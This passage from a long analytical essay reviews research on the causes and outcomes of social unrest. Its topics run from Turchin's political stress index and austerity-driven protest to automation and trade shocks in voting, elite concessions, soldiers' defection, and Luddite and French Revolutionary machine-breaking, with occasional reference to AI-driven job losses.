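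Structural-demographic theory, as they call it, attributes the pressure to three trends. Most people's living standards fall behind the growth of the economy, too many people compete for elite positions, and the state runs short of money and trust. The index of political stress multiplies a measure of each:

- Mass mobilisation potential is the inverse of the relative wage, multiplied by the share of people who live in cities and the share aged 20 to 29. The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person.
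- Elite mobilisation potential is the inverse of the average elite income (again relative to GDP per person), multiplied by the number of elites for each government post.
- State fiscal distress is public debt as a share of GDP, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government.

Moderate changes compound quickly when they are multiplied together. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that half the population works and that the urban and young shares stay constant.

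| | Before | After | Effect on stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative wage | 1.0 | 0.8 | × 1.25 |
| Elite share of the population | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
| Average elite income, as a multiple of GDP per person | 25 | 20 | × 1.25 |
| Public debt, as a share of GDP | 50% | 75% | × 1.5 |
| Share of people who distrust the government | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |

Political stress more than quadruples, although no single measure doubles. The elite's share of GDP rises from 50% to 60% as the workers' share falls, but more people now divide it, so the average member of the elite is worse off and has more rivals for each post. Turchin and Korotayev regard this competition within the elite as the most important cause of state breakdown. Popular misery contributes, but they argue that relieving it doesn't end a crisis while the elite is still too large.

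The relative wage falls whenever the economy grows faster than wages, even if nobody's pay falls. If AI raised output by a third and left wages unchanged, the first part of the index would rise by a third.

Turchin's index depends on its assumptions more than it appears to. He calculated the size of the American elite from the relative wage instead of counting it year by year, assuming that more people move up into the elite when labour is cheap. The elite part of the index therefore rises after wages lag, whether or not more people are observed seeking elite positions. The index also includes distrust of government, which could be an early sign of the instability that the index is supposed to predict.

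### The 2010 forecast

In 2010 Turchin wrote in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. He pointed to four trends that had changed direction in the 1970s: stagnating or falling real wages, a growing gap between rich and poor, a surplus of young people with advanced degrees, and rapidly rising public debt (quoted in Goldstone, 2023, *A review essay on End Times*).

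Turchin and Korotayev tested this forecast against a database of news reports that runs to 2018 and counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people separately from riots. In the United States and Britain, both had fallen to very low levels before 2010 and then rose sharply, about tenfold in the United States. France, Italy and Spain followed a similar pattern. In a postscript from 2020, the year of the pandemic and the George Floyd protests, Turchin and Korotayev added that periods of high instability typically last ten to fifteen years.

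Turchin deserves some credit for his 2010 forecast of unrest, because extending the recent trend would have meant predicting continued calm, as several prominent writers did. Goldstone also points to the storming of the US Capitol in January 2021, a few months after he and Turchin warned of political violence in a magazine essay. Goldstone admits that he is anything but objective, since he invented the original model. In *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan*, Orlandi and Turchin (2025) still describe the forecast as a success.

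Turchin's forecast is much weaker as a test of the theory. He predicted an increase without saying how large it would be, and after decades of decline an increase was easier to get right than a number. He also didn't publish the details of the American model until 2013. Separately, he expected a fifty-year cycle of violence to peak around 2020, for reasons unrelated to wages or elites. He left this cycle out of the model, but it predicts the same rise, so the rise can't show which of the two explains it.

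The theory also has trouble explaining the other countries. If pressure builds slowly inside each country, it is odd that five of them turned at the same time. A shared cause seems more likely, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, which make protests easier to organise and report. In the United States, demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated in the 1960s. The theory's best modern confirmation therefore comes mainly from peaceful protest, although the theory is about civil wars and state collapse.

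### Are there too many elites?

Critics object most to the idea of elite overproduction. An article in Persuasion accuses Turchin of changing his definition of an elite to suit the period, sometimes meaning people with high incomes and sometimes holders of rare positions such as elected office. In a review quoted in the article, Francis Fukuyama complains that Turchin's elite can be the top 1% of earners, the top 10%, or anyone with a professional job and a degree. Such a flexible definition makes it easy to find a surplus of elites in almost any era.

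If the elite means graduates, American graduates don't look much like South Korean lawyers in 1960. Median household income was $117,600 for Americans with a bachelor's degree, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5% of recent graduates were unemployed, and graduates were no more likely than thirty years earlier to work in jobs below their qualifications. If the elite means novelists and history professors, more people have always wanted those jobs than could make a living at them. According to the article, most of Donald Trump's new supporters were working-class voters, not frustrated academics.

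Another objection is that the model shows pressure rising in the northern United States in the decades before the Civil War, but in Turchin's own data, riots in four northern states peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then declined.

Turchin replies that his critics criticise his data and ignore his theory. In *Why theory is important*, he answers the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found the data basically accurate but wondered whether Turchin had chosen the series that fitted. Turchin says the theory determined which variables he used. That is a fair defence against cherry-picking, but it doesn't settle what counts as an elite.

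Persuasion is right that the concept is too loose, but its evidence on graduates is from about 2024 and could go out of date. If AI takes over much of the work that new lawyers, analysts and programmers do, the United States would have many educated people whose expectations had been reasonable when they chose their degrees. Huntington thought unemployed graduates were the most dangerous of the unemployed because they plan revolutions, while people with little schooling cause more frequent but less serious trouble.

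### Spending cuts and the cost of unrest

Job losses and stagnant wages affect people gradually, whereas a budget cut takes something away on a known date, and people know which government did it. In *Austerity and Anarchy* (2020), Jacopo Ponticelli and Hans-Joachim Voth counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in European countries each year from 1919 to 2008. Countries averaged about one and a half such incidents in years when government spending grew, and about three in years when the government cut spending by 5% of GDP or more.

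Ponticelli and Voth found that spending cuts were linked to unrest even after accounting for economic growth. Without that adjustment, the link might have reflected the effect of recessions, when governments usually cut spending. Tax rises had much less effect, perhaps because cuts fall more heavily on people who depend on the state. Cuts were less likely to be followed by unrest in countries where other institutions restrained the government.

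Together with Turchin's theory, this implies that an indebted government has no safe choice, because more borrowing raises his index of political stress and spending cuts lead to protests. A government could face this problem if it had to support millions of displaced workers while its payroll tax revenue fell.

*Measuring Social Unrest Using Media Reports*, by Philip Barrett and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (2020), presents a monthly index of unrest in 130 countries, based on the number of press articles about protests and riots. An episode of unrest makes another slightly more likely over the next six months, both in the same country and in neighboring countries. But a country's long-run average predicts future unrest at least as well as its most recent episode does. Forecasts of unrest should therefore start from how often the country has had it before, and adjust only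 a little for recent events.

Metodij Hadzi-Vaskov, Samuel Pienknagura and Luca Ricci (2021) used the same index in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Social Unrest*. They found that a major episode of unrest lowers GDP by about 1% after 18 months, mostly because people spend less and output falls in manufacturing and services. The loss is smaller in countries with strong institutions. Losing 1% of GDP is serious but hardly ruinous for a government, and many governments would accept that loss rather than give up power.

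### Lost jobs and votes

Machines and imports have destroyed many jobs in rich democracies in recent decades, mostly without causing riots. English farm labourers smashed threshing machines in 1830, but the Americans who lost factory jobs to Chinese competition after 2000 expressed their anger by voting and did not attack ports or container ships.

*Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) compares parts of the United States whose industries faced more or less competition from China. A town's factories might have been failing for other reasons, so the paper uses other rich countries' imports from China in the same industries as an instrumental variable. Those imports reflect China's growing strength as an exporter and have little to do with any particular American town.

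Districts that faced more competition moved away from the political centre, but in different directions. Those with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those where most people belonged to ethnic minorities became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. The political effect of economic loss thus depended on who suffered it. This resembles the finding of Cederman and colleagues that group identity matters in civil wars, although the outcome here was a change in who was elected to Congress.

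Automation has helped the radical right in western Europe. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 countries between 1999 and 2015. Some voters may already have lost a better job to robots, so their current job doesn't reliably show whether robots have harmed them. The researchers therefore estimated which job each voter would probably have held in the labour market before robots arrived. They measured exposure by combining this estimate with how easily machines could do the job and how fast the country was installing robots. More exposed voters were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after the researchers accounted for views on immigration and cultural attitudes.

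In *Political machinery*, Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen (2018) found that Trump did better in the 2016 American presidential election in areas with more robots. They estimate that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the presidency, if the use of robots had not grown in the years just before the vote.

In a separate note, Autor and his co-authors made a similar calculation about trade. It suggests that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both claims can be true, because fewer than 80,000 votes decided those states and almost any influence was large enough to change the result. The calculations show that job losses can matter in a close election, but not that they explain most of Trump's support.

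Spending cuts can also change how people vote without causing riots. Thiemo Fetzer (2019), in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?*, found that the people and places that lost most from British welfare cuts after 2010 moved towards the UK Independence Party. His estimates suggest that without the cuts, Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union.

Angeles argued, plausibly, that people who can vote will do so before they riot, because voting is much easier. But the European workers he had in mind wanted redistribution from the rich, while the parties that gained votes because of trade and robots mostly promised to restrict immigration and imports. Displaced workers can vote for a party that opposes foreign competition, but they will struggle to find one that campaigns against industrial robots.

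Workers may also not know why they lost their jobs, though telling them seems to change little. In three survey experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang (2022) told American workers about the effects of automation. They became more convinced that machines threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade stayed the same.

These people only read about automation in a survey, and losing a job to a machine could change their minds more. AI also threatens different workers than robots and Chinese imports did. Those mainly hurt factory workers, who often lived in places with few other employers, while much of the work that AI can do takes place in city offices. Unemployed accountants may not vote as unemployed steelworkers did.

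### Did policy help the people who lost their jobs?

The United States already had a programme for workers displaced by trade, Trade Adjustment Assistance, but it reached very few of them. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson calculated that for every $1,000 of additional Chinese imports per worker in an area, government payments of all kinds rose by about $58 per resident. Only about 23 cents of that came from the programme. Most of the rest was medical, disability and retirement benefits, which supported people who had left work for good and did little to get them new jobs.

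After 2016, the voters in these places had a president who had campaigned on their behalf. Trump's first big tax law cut the federal tax rate on company profits from 35% to 21%, which helped the firms that owned the robots. In 2018 and 2019 he put tariffs on imported steel, washing machines and a large share of Chinese goods. In *Help for the Heartland?*, Autor, Anne Beck, Dorn and Hanson (2024) found that the tariffs did not raise employment in the industries they protected. Retaliatory tariffs from other countries reduced employment, mainly in farming, and federal subsidies to farmers made up for only part of the loss.

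The tariffs made people in the protected areas less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Trump in 2020, even though those areas had gained no jobs. People may have valued a president who took their side, or they may not yet have known that the policy had failed. Either way, a politician could win over displaced workers without improving their position or taking anything from the owners of the machines.

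## When has unrest forced elites to share power, and when was it crushed?

Displaced American workers could vote, even if the president they helped to elect did little for them. People who have no vote, or whose rulers rig elections, have to frighten the elite or remove it. Researchers find it hard to measure how often this works, because they can't observe a ruler's fear directly and because people sometimes riot when they see that a government is about to give way. In those cases, the expectation of reform caused the riot.

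### Revolutions abroad

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, dealt with this problem by studying how European countries responded to revolutions elsewhere. The French revolution of 1848 showed the king of Denmark that his throne might be at risk and gave his opponents an example to follow, but Danish politics had not caused it. As revolution spread across central Europe that March, he promised to widen the franchise.

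Aidt and Jensen listed 42 revolutionary events between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones for their main results. An event counted if rival armed camps with substantial popular support each controlled important parts of a state for at least a month. They left out coups, civil wars and each country's own revolutions.

In 12 western European countries, one more revolution elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The long-run effect is about 30 points, because most of any increase carries over into later years. In a separate analysis of when reforms happened, with data on up to 21 countries, one more revolution abroad raised the odds of a reform by 75%. For a country with a 5% chance of reform in a normal year, that would raise the chance to about 8%.

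To test whether liberal ideas caused both the revolutions and the reforms, Aidt and Jensen counted how many of 371 liberal writers were living in each country or in exile from it. The number of writers had no detectable effect on the franchise, and the effect of revolutions remained. Unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter at least two and a half times as much as the measured ones to explain away that effect.

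The study's weakness is that revolutions came in waves, mainly in 1820, 1830, 1848 and 1917–18. A simple count of them is almost the same for every country in a given year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that hit the whole continent, such as a bad harvest. Aidt and Jensen partly solve this by giving more weight to nearby revolutions, which lets them compare countries within the same year. They still find an effect, though they estimate it less precisely. They also repeat the Earl Grey quotation that Osborne later challenged, but their statistics don't depend on it.

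Rulers usually conceded as little as they could. Many let more people vote for the lower house of parliament but kept an upper house that could veto its laws. In Aidt and Jensen's model, a revolution in a neighboring country can also lead to a crackdown, if repression is easy or the elite would lose a great deal under democracy. The data support a related prediction, that revolutions abroad lead to less reform in more unequal countries.

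The political scientist Adam Przeworski came to a similar conclusion from worldwide data. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), he found that elites extended the vote to poorer classes in response to revolutionary threats. Women, however, mostly got the vote because parties that already competed for working-class support hoped to gain from women's votes.

### Drought and riots in Africa

*The Democratic Window of Opportunity* (Aidt and Leon, 2014) studied 41 countries in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, using drought as an instrumental variable for riots. Drought can drive hungry people into crowded towns, where they may riot, and it doesn't depend on whether a government is about to reform. The paper defined a drought as a year among the driest 20%, and measured rioting by adding up the days each riot lasted.

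A drought raised the logarithm of riot days by 0.38 the following year. An increase of one in that logarithm raised the probability of a regime transition, a year later again, by 44 percentage points. Multiplying the two gives the effect of a drought that works through riots:

0.38 × 44 = 16.7 percentage points.

The average probability of a transition in any year was only 5.7%. Of the 43 transitions, seven moved away from democracy, but Aidt and Leon found that governments had made democratic concessions in 28. The results were much the same when they counted only those 28.

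The 16.7-point estimate is probably too high. If a fifth of all years were droughts and each added 16.7 points, droughts would account for about 3.3 of the 5.7 points, or more than half of all the transitions in Africa over 18 years. The link between drought and riots is also statistically weak, which makes the estimate less reliable. Without the instrumental variable, a typical increase in rioting goes with a rise of only 2.4 points. Repression may distort that estimate too, by increasing riots while preventing reform, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

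Some concessions were also worth very little. In Togo, after months of strikes and street fighting, President Eyadéma legalised opposition parties in 1991 and agreed to a national conference on democracy. He then won 96% of the vote in a presidential election that the opposition boycotted because it expected fraud. He ruled until he died in 2005, and his son succeeded him.

### How often do the poor force a transition?

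Even if threats cause some reforms, most reforms might have other causes. *Inequality and Regime Change* (Haggard and Kaufman 2012) reviews the history of every transition to democracy between 1980 and 2000 on two standard lists, to see whether each happened roughly as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory says. A transition qualified only if poor people or groups representing them threatened the rulers' hold on power in a conflict over inequality, and the rulers gave way, apparently because repression would have harmed them more.

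Haggard and Kaufman counted 36 of 65 transitions on one list and 33 of 57 on the other as fitting the theory, including many doubtful cases. In Niger, for example, the opposition came mainly from students and a union of 39,000 civil servants, who were defending their own benefits against spending cuts. Without the doubtful cases, only about a third of transitions fit the theory.

The other transitions had various causes. American troops removed the ruler of Panama in 1989. In Paraguay the same year, the dictator's second-in-command overthrew him without serious pressure from street protests. Mexico's ruling party faced its main challenge from business leaders and a party that wanted less redistribution. In Chile the outgoing regime secured senate seats for itself and a continuing role for the army, so it had less to fear from an election.

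Inequality didn't have the effect that the theory predicts either. Between 29% and 34% of transitions, depending on the measure, took place in the most unequal third of countries, where Acemoglu and Robinson expected elites to choose repression. Most of those transitions involved conflict over distribution. *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change* (Haggard, Kaufman and Teo, 2016) later extended the data to 2008. The book that followed, which includes Teo's (2016) chapter *Modeling Democratic Transitions*, again concluded that inequality played a limited role.

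These counts may somewhat understate the support for the theory. An elite that reforms early enough never faces mass protests, and Haggard and Kaufman counted a threat without protests only if there had been mass protests recently, so they could have missed such cases. Their method also can't show how often protest fails, because they started with countries that had become democratic.

In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote a broader objection from the economist Roger Congleton. He points out that European countries adopted their liberal reforms through the existing rules for changing the constitution, that many reforms came without a large revolt, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. The use of legal procedure proves little, since a frightened parliament can still follow the rules. The failed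 demonstrations support his objection better. Aidt and colleagues accept that a shock brings reform only where underlying economic conditions have already brought a country close to it.

### Why restive Russian peasants got fewer seats

All this research asks whether reform is more likely during unrest. Castañeda Dower and colleagues point out that repression and redistribution are also more likely then, and that the people who cause the most trouble may not be the ones who benefit. They studied the local assemblies that Tsar Alexander II created in 1864, and measured unrest in each district by the share of years between 1851 and 1863 with any recorded disturbance.

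If a typical district had moved from the calmest quarter of the 365 districts to the most restive quarter, the peasants' share of seats would have fallen from 48.3% to an estimated 38.5%. The seats mattered because districts where peasants held more of them spent more on public services and taxed the nobility more.

A simple comparison without instrumental variables finds a loss of only about one percentage point. Castañeda Dower and colleagues think gaps in the police records hide most of the effect. Their larger estimate uses serfdom as an instrument. Peasants in districts with many serfs might have got fewer seats even without unrest, because those districts had many noble estates and seats depended partly on property. But a second instrument, the district's religious mix, has little to do with serfdom and gives similar results.

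Two examples show what officials may have been thinking. Solikamsk, in the Urals, had a history of large peasant uprisings, and the authorities gave its gentry more assembly seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them. In peaceful districts of what is now Chuvashia, with a similar number of nobles, they let the peasants dominate. The government was designing the assemblies itself and preferred not to fill them with people it feared, so a theory of commitment isn't needed to explain the difference.

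The Russian result is compatible with Aidt and Jensen's. Defeat in the Crimean War and fear of a peasant revolt put reform on the national agenda, and officials then divided the benefits among districts. The districts that contributed most to a national crisis can therefore gain the least from the reform it produces.

Alexander had also hoped that freeing the serfs would calm them. In 1856, as Castañeda Dower and colleagues recount, he argued for abolishing serfdom "from above" before the peasants did it from below. *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015) compares unrest among serfs and other peasants before and after the emancipation of 1861. Disturbances rose sharply among the former serfs but barely changed among the other peasants, whom the reform did not free.

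Russia's 1861 emancipation decree gave serfs their legal freedom at once, but it left the division of the land largely to local nobles, who kept as much as they could. Finkel and Gehlbach, in *Reform and Rebellion in Weak States*, argue that people treat a promised reform as a contract and rebel when officials break it. Broken promises are more likely in a weak state, which has to rely on the people who will lose from a reform to carry it out. Abolishing feudal dues in revolutionary France and ending private tax collection in the Ottoman Empire also increased rural unrest.

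Tocqueville blamed this kind of revolt on rising expectations. In Finkel and Gehlbach's account, the peasants expected only what the tsar had promised them. This suggests that an elite can reduce the risk of revolt by keeping its promises or by promising less.

### War and taxes on the rich

Getting the vote doesn't necessarily make a society more equal. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that since the Stone Age, only four kinds of violent shock have greatly reduced inequality: wars that mobilise whole populations, revolutions that transform society, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of income fell from 19.9% in 1938 to 6.4% in 1945, after the government had controlled rents and dividends and American bombing had destroyed much of the country's capital. Scheidel found that the effects of democracy, education, land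 reform and economic crises were usually small or temporary, or depended on violence or the fear of it.

Scheidel acknowledges that violence didn't always reduce inequality. After the Black Death, labour was scarce and wages rose in England, although parliament passed laws to hold them down. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to the shortage of workers by tying peasants to the land. The shortage gave workers bargaining power, but landlords could still use force to stop them bargaining.

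In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage offer a narrower explanation, based on top rates of income and inheritance tax in 20 countries over two centuries. Governments raised these rates steeply during and after the mass wars of the twentieth century. The top rate of American income tax went from 7% before the First World War to 77% in 1918. Countries that stayed neutral, such as Sweden and the Netherlands, raised their rates much less. Extending the vote and rising inequality did little to raise rates.

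Scheve and Stasavage think the war changed what people considered fair. The state was conscripting poor men to fight while factory owners made large profits from arms contracts. The left could argue that the state should conscript wealth as well, and even many conservatives found this hard to answer. On this view, voters tax the rich heavily when the state has given the rich an unfair advantage, not simply because they are rich. Wartime governments also raise taxes because they need money, but that alone doesn't explain why they take so much more of it from the rich.

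Acemoglu and Robinson support their theory partly with the growth of British taxes between 1867 and 1927. Some of that growth probably came from the First World War and the debts it left behind, which casts doubt on this evidence. War may also help people get the vote in the first place, and Aidt and Jensen found some evidence that it did.

Scheidel's book makes peaceful pressure look weak mainly because it sets a high standard for success. A movement can win pensions, safety laws or the right to strike without cutting the top 1%'s share of income by two thirds. Scheve and Stasavage's findings are stronger evidence against peaceful pressure, because they suggest that decades of voting had little effect on top tax rates until a war came. But the people who demanded conscription of wealth were mostly unions, parties and voters who stayed within the law. Peaceful pressure worked when the elite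 needed something only ordinary people could provide, as when the government couldn't fight a war without their labour and their sons.

### Peaceful and armed campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, found that 53% of mainly nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. The study covered 323 campaigns, each with at least 1,000 participants, that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or found a separate state. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within a year of its peak.

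Chenoweth and Stephan explain this largely by the number of participants. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000, four times as many as the average violent one. Grandparents and office workers can join a boycott or a march, but few will join a guerrilla band. A movement with people from every part of society can also stop more of the economy and is more likely to include relatives of officials and soldiers.

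Some of the gap may exist because people take up arms in the most hopeless cases. The data may also omit peaceful movements that the police broke up before they grew large enough to notice. And many campaigns that Chenoweth and Stephan classify as nonviolent included some rioting. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004. That agrees with Aidt and Leon's results for Africa, and it doesn't directly contradict Chenoweth and Stephan, because the campaigns they classify as violent were mostly armed insurgencies. The safest reading is that armed insurgency makes success less likely, while the evidence on rioting is mixed.

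Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States, that would be about 12 million people. Activists turned this into the "3.5% rule", but the evidence is much weaker than that name suggests. Few campaigns became that large, and most successful ones succeeded with fewer people. More people also join when a government already seems about to fall. Barbara Geddes, quoted by Castañeda Dower and colleagues, observed that mass protest in Latin America usually came late, after opposition had become less risky.

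The rule also has exceptions, as Chenoweth acknowledged in a 2020 paper. The uprising that began in Bahrain in 2011 failed even though more than 6% of the population joined it, and an uprising in Brunei in 1962 also passed the threshold and failed. In Hong Kong in June 2019, about 4.5% of the population marched, even by the police estimate of 338,000 people. The government withdrew the extradition law that had started the protests but refused the demand for free elections, and Beijing imposed a severe security law the following year.

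The 3.5% rule is also little help with ordinary policy. The campaigns in the data were trying to remove governments or change borders, so forecasters can't use the figure to estimate how many people it takes to win a tax or stop a construction project.

Both nonviolent and violent campaigns have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns and about 8% of violent ones had succeeded since 2010. Peak participation in the average nonviolent campaign had fallen from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3%. Social media lets people gather a crowd within days, but it doesn't give them the organisation to keep a strike going for months, and it helps the police identify them. Governments have also learned from one another how to divide and outlast a movement. Nonviolent campaigns still succeeded about four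 times as often as violent ones.

### Why soldiers and police often decide the result

Rulers depend on security forces to suppress unrest. Chenoweth and Stephan found that resistance campaigns were much more likely to succeed if members of those forces refused orders or changed sides. Some of these defections are a result of the campaign's success, since officers prefer to join the winning side. But a government also has few ways left to resist once its forces stop obeying orders.

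Each soldier has to guess what the others will do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a soldier who refuses to shoot suffers a loss of 8 if the regime survives, because it will imprison him. If he obeys and the regime falls, he loses 2. Let p be the chance, in his view, that it will fall. He refuses if

8 × (1 − p) < 2 × p,

which means that p must be above 0.8. Now suppose that his neighbours are in the crowd, so that shooting costs him another 4 whoever wins. He then refuses if p is above 0.4. A large and varied crowd helps in two ways, because it makes the regime look more likely to fall and makes obedience more painful.

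This is also why armies can collapse suddenly. A few refusals raise p for everyone else. In February 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators in Petrograd. They mutinied the next morning, and within two days most of the garrison had joined them. But if a refusal stays isolated, the government can find someone else to give the order. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the Tiananmen Square protesters. The authorities imprisoned him, and other commanders carried out the attack.

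Rulers know this and choose their soldiers accordingly. The political scientist Eva Bellin, in *Reconsidering the Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2012), argues that an army is more willing to shoot if its officers owe their careers to the ruler's family or sect and would lose everything with him. Tunisia's army had few such ties to President Ben Ali, who had kept it small, and it did not save him in 2011. In Syria, many senior officers came from the president's own Alawite minority and fought for him. The Sunni monarchy in Bahrain had largely kept the Shia majority out of its security forces and recruited Sunnis from abroad, who had no relatives in the crowd. (An automated police force would have none either.)

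Soldiers who abandon a ruler don't necessarily hand power to the protesters. Egypt's generals removed President Mubarak in 2011 and kept their own budget and businesses. Two years later they overthrew his elected successor.

### Poland in 1981 and 1989

The Polish trade union Solidarity had about 10 million members in 1981, more than a quarter of the population, but the government still crushed it that December. General Jaruzelski declared martial law, and police interned thousands of activists and broke the strikes. In 1988, a much smaller wave of strikes led Jaruzelski to open talks. The government let Solidarity compete for about a third of the seats in parliament's main chamber in June 1989. Solidarity won all of them and formed a government within months.

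The government's position had become much worse, while the number of protesters had fallen and so can't explain the difference. The economy was failing, and ministers needed workers to accept painful price rises willingly, which they could not achieve through martial law. Mikhail Gorbachev had also made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the Polish communists.

Poland's elite thought it could survive the terms. The agreement reserved most seats in the main chamber for the communists and their allies, and Jaruzelski became president. Solidarity had kept an organisation alive underground, so the government could bargain with somebody who was able to call off a strike or start another. Togo's opposition had secured a conference and an election but could not force Eyadéma to hold the election fairly.

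Bahrain's monarchy needed very little from the protesters because it relied largely on oil revenue and foreigners made up most of the workforce. When that did not seem enough to protect it, Saudi Arabia and its neighbours sent troops across the causeway in March 2011.

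## What happened when English and French workers rose against machines?

Like Bahrain's monarchy in 2011, the owners of textile machinery in Regency England could count on soldiers to act against a crowd. When workers in three regions broke machines between 1811 and 1813, the government sent about 12,000 troops to stop them, though historians' figures vary. The Duke of Wellington had fewer than 10,000 when he began his campaign against Napoleon's armies in Portugal in 1808.

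The workers called themselves Luddites after Ned Ludd, an apprentice said to have smashed his master's knitting frame with a hammer. Most of the organisers were skilled men, and their complaints differed by region. In Nottinghamshire, Leicestershire and Derbyshire, framework knitters made stockings and lace on a type of hand-operated frame that was over 200 years old. They accepted the frame itself but objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired people without an apprenticeship, or produced "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from a wide sheet of knitted cloth. Luddite bands broke these employers' frames and generally left others alone.

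In Yorkshire, croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy shears, attacked shearing frames that could do the work with far fewer men. In Lancashire, crowds attacked factories with steam-powered looms. Food was expensive in 1812, and coal miners joined in although no machine threatened their jobs.

Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in early 1812. A special court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813, and courts in the affected regions hanged more than thirty over two years. The government also paid spies to inform on the most restless districts. Some employers defended themselves, and at Middleton, near Manchester, people guarding Daniel Burton's loom factory killed five attackers in April 1812. The historian George Rudé counted the deaths in more than twenty major English riots and demonstrations between 1736 and 1848. By his count, crowds killed no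 more than a dozen people, while soldiers killed 630 and the courts hanged 118.

### What the machine owners lost and kept

The first wave of attacks in the Midlands destroyed about 1,000 of the region's 25,000 frames, a loss of at most £10,000. Damage across all three regions came to perhaps £100,000. Some Nottingham employers raised wages and stopped making cut-ups, and some Yorkshire owners stopped using shearing frames in 1812.

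These concessions didn't last. They illustrate the commitment problem on a small scale, since an employer who raised wages out of fear could lower them once the troops had restored order. The knitters also tried to get a law against cut-ups. The House of Commons passed a version of it in July 1812, but the House of Lords rejected it. Meanwhile, Parliament was removing workers' existing legal protections, repealing old restrictions on the woollen industry in 1809 and the apprenticeship laws in 1814.

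Many croppers lost their work to machines. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), cites contemporary figures showing that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. By then, 1,170 of the county's 3,378 croppers had no work.

Machine-breaking delayed the adoption of some machines in some places. After riots in Wiltshire between 1799 and 1802, clothiers there did without the gig mill, which raised the nap on cloth, until after 1815. An attack in Leicester in 1787 seems to have kept mechanised spinning out of the town for a generation. In 1792 weavers burned a Manchester factory containing 24 power looms, and Alessandro Nuvolari's *The "Machine Breakers" and the Industrial Revolution* (2002) argues that this was the main reason the industry adopted the power loom late. Early power looms also worked badly, so the fire may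 not explain the whole delay. The West Country, where workers resisted woollen machinery most successfully, was also losing the woollen trade to Yorkshire.

### Why rulers came to side with inventors

The English Parliament banned gig mills in 1551, and several German cities banned the ribbon loom in the seventeenth century. Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *The Technology Trap* (2019) that such bans made sense for rulers, who gained little from a new machine and had reason to fear the craftsmen it put out of work. In his account, British rulers later began protecting machines because merchants and manufacturers gained political influence and because competition with other countries made falling behind more dangerous than a riot at home.

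Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, also emphasises competition between states in *The Lever of Riches* (1990). A government that blocks an invention may lose trade and military power to a neighbour that allows it. After crowds wrecked spinning machines in 1779, Lancashire magistrates similarly concluded that banning the machines in one county would only move them to the next, and that banning them throughout Britain would benefit foreigners.

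Competition gave both British and French ministers a reason to want machines. In the 1780s the French state paid for English-style equipment and attracted English mechanics to build it. Since both governments had the same motive, something else must explain the difference between them.

### France in 1789

The historian Jeff Horn argues in *The Path Not Taken* (2006) that revolution explains why the workers' resistance had different results in the two countries. Machine owners in both faced riots, but French crowds had just helped to bring down a government, and after 1789 many French manufacturers decided that new machinery wasn't worth the risk.

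Before the Revolution, French workers had broken machines much less often than English workers. But on 14 July 1789, the day Parisians stormed the Bastille, 200 to 300 woollen workers forced their way past royal troops on the bridges at Rouen, in Normandy, and destroyed cotton machines in the suburb of Saint-Sever. Attacks continued until October, by which time crowds around Rouen had destroyed more than 700 spinning jennies, which let one person spin many threads at once.

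The authorities in Rouen fought back, hanging six people for their part in an August riot and training cannon on the roads from the industrial suburbs. Authorities elsewhere gave way. In September a crowd in Troyes, in southern Champagne, murdered the mayor, Claude Huez, who had been accused on posters of favouring machines. The next day the city's rulers banned mechanised spinning, even though this put at least 800 people out of work. Leading textile firms there dropped their plans to buy English-style machines and turned to linen and fine hand-woven cotton.

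In Saint-Étienne, a metalworking town near Lyon, Jacques Sauvade had spent six years developing a water-powered mill for making tableware and locks. Fork-makers gathered outside his workshop on 1 September 1789. Sauvade promised to delay his work and handed two essential cylinders to the mayor, but a crowd destroyed the workshop anyway. Troops arrived too late, perhaps on purpose, and Sauvade recovered less than a third of his 5,000-livre investment. He eventually moved his fork-making to the Vosges, in eastern France, where it flourished.

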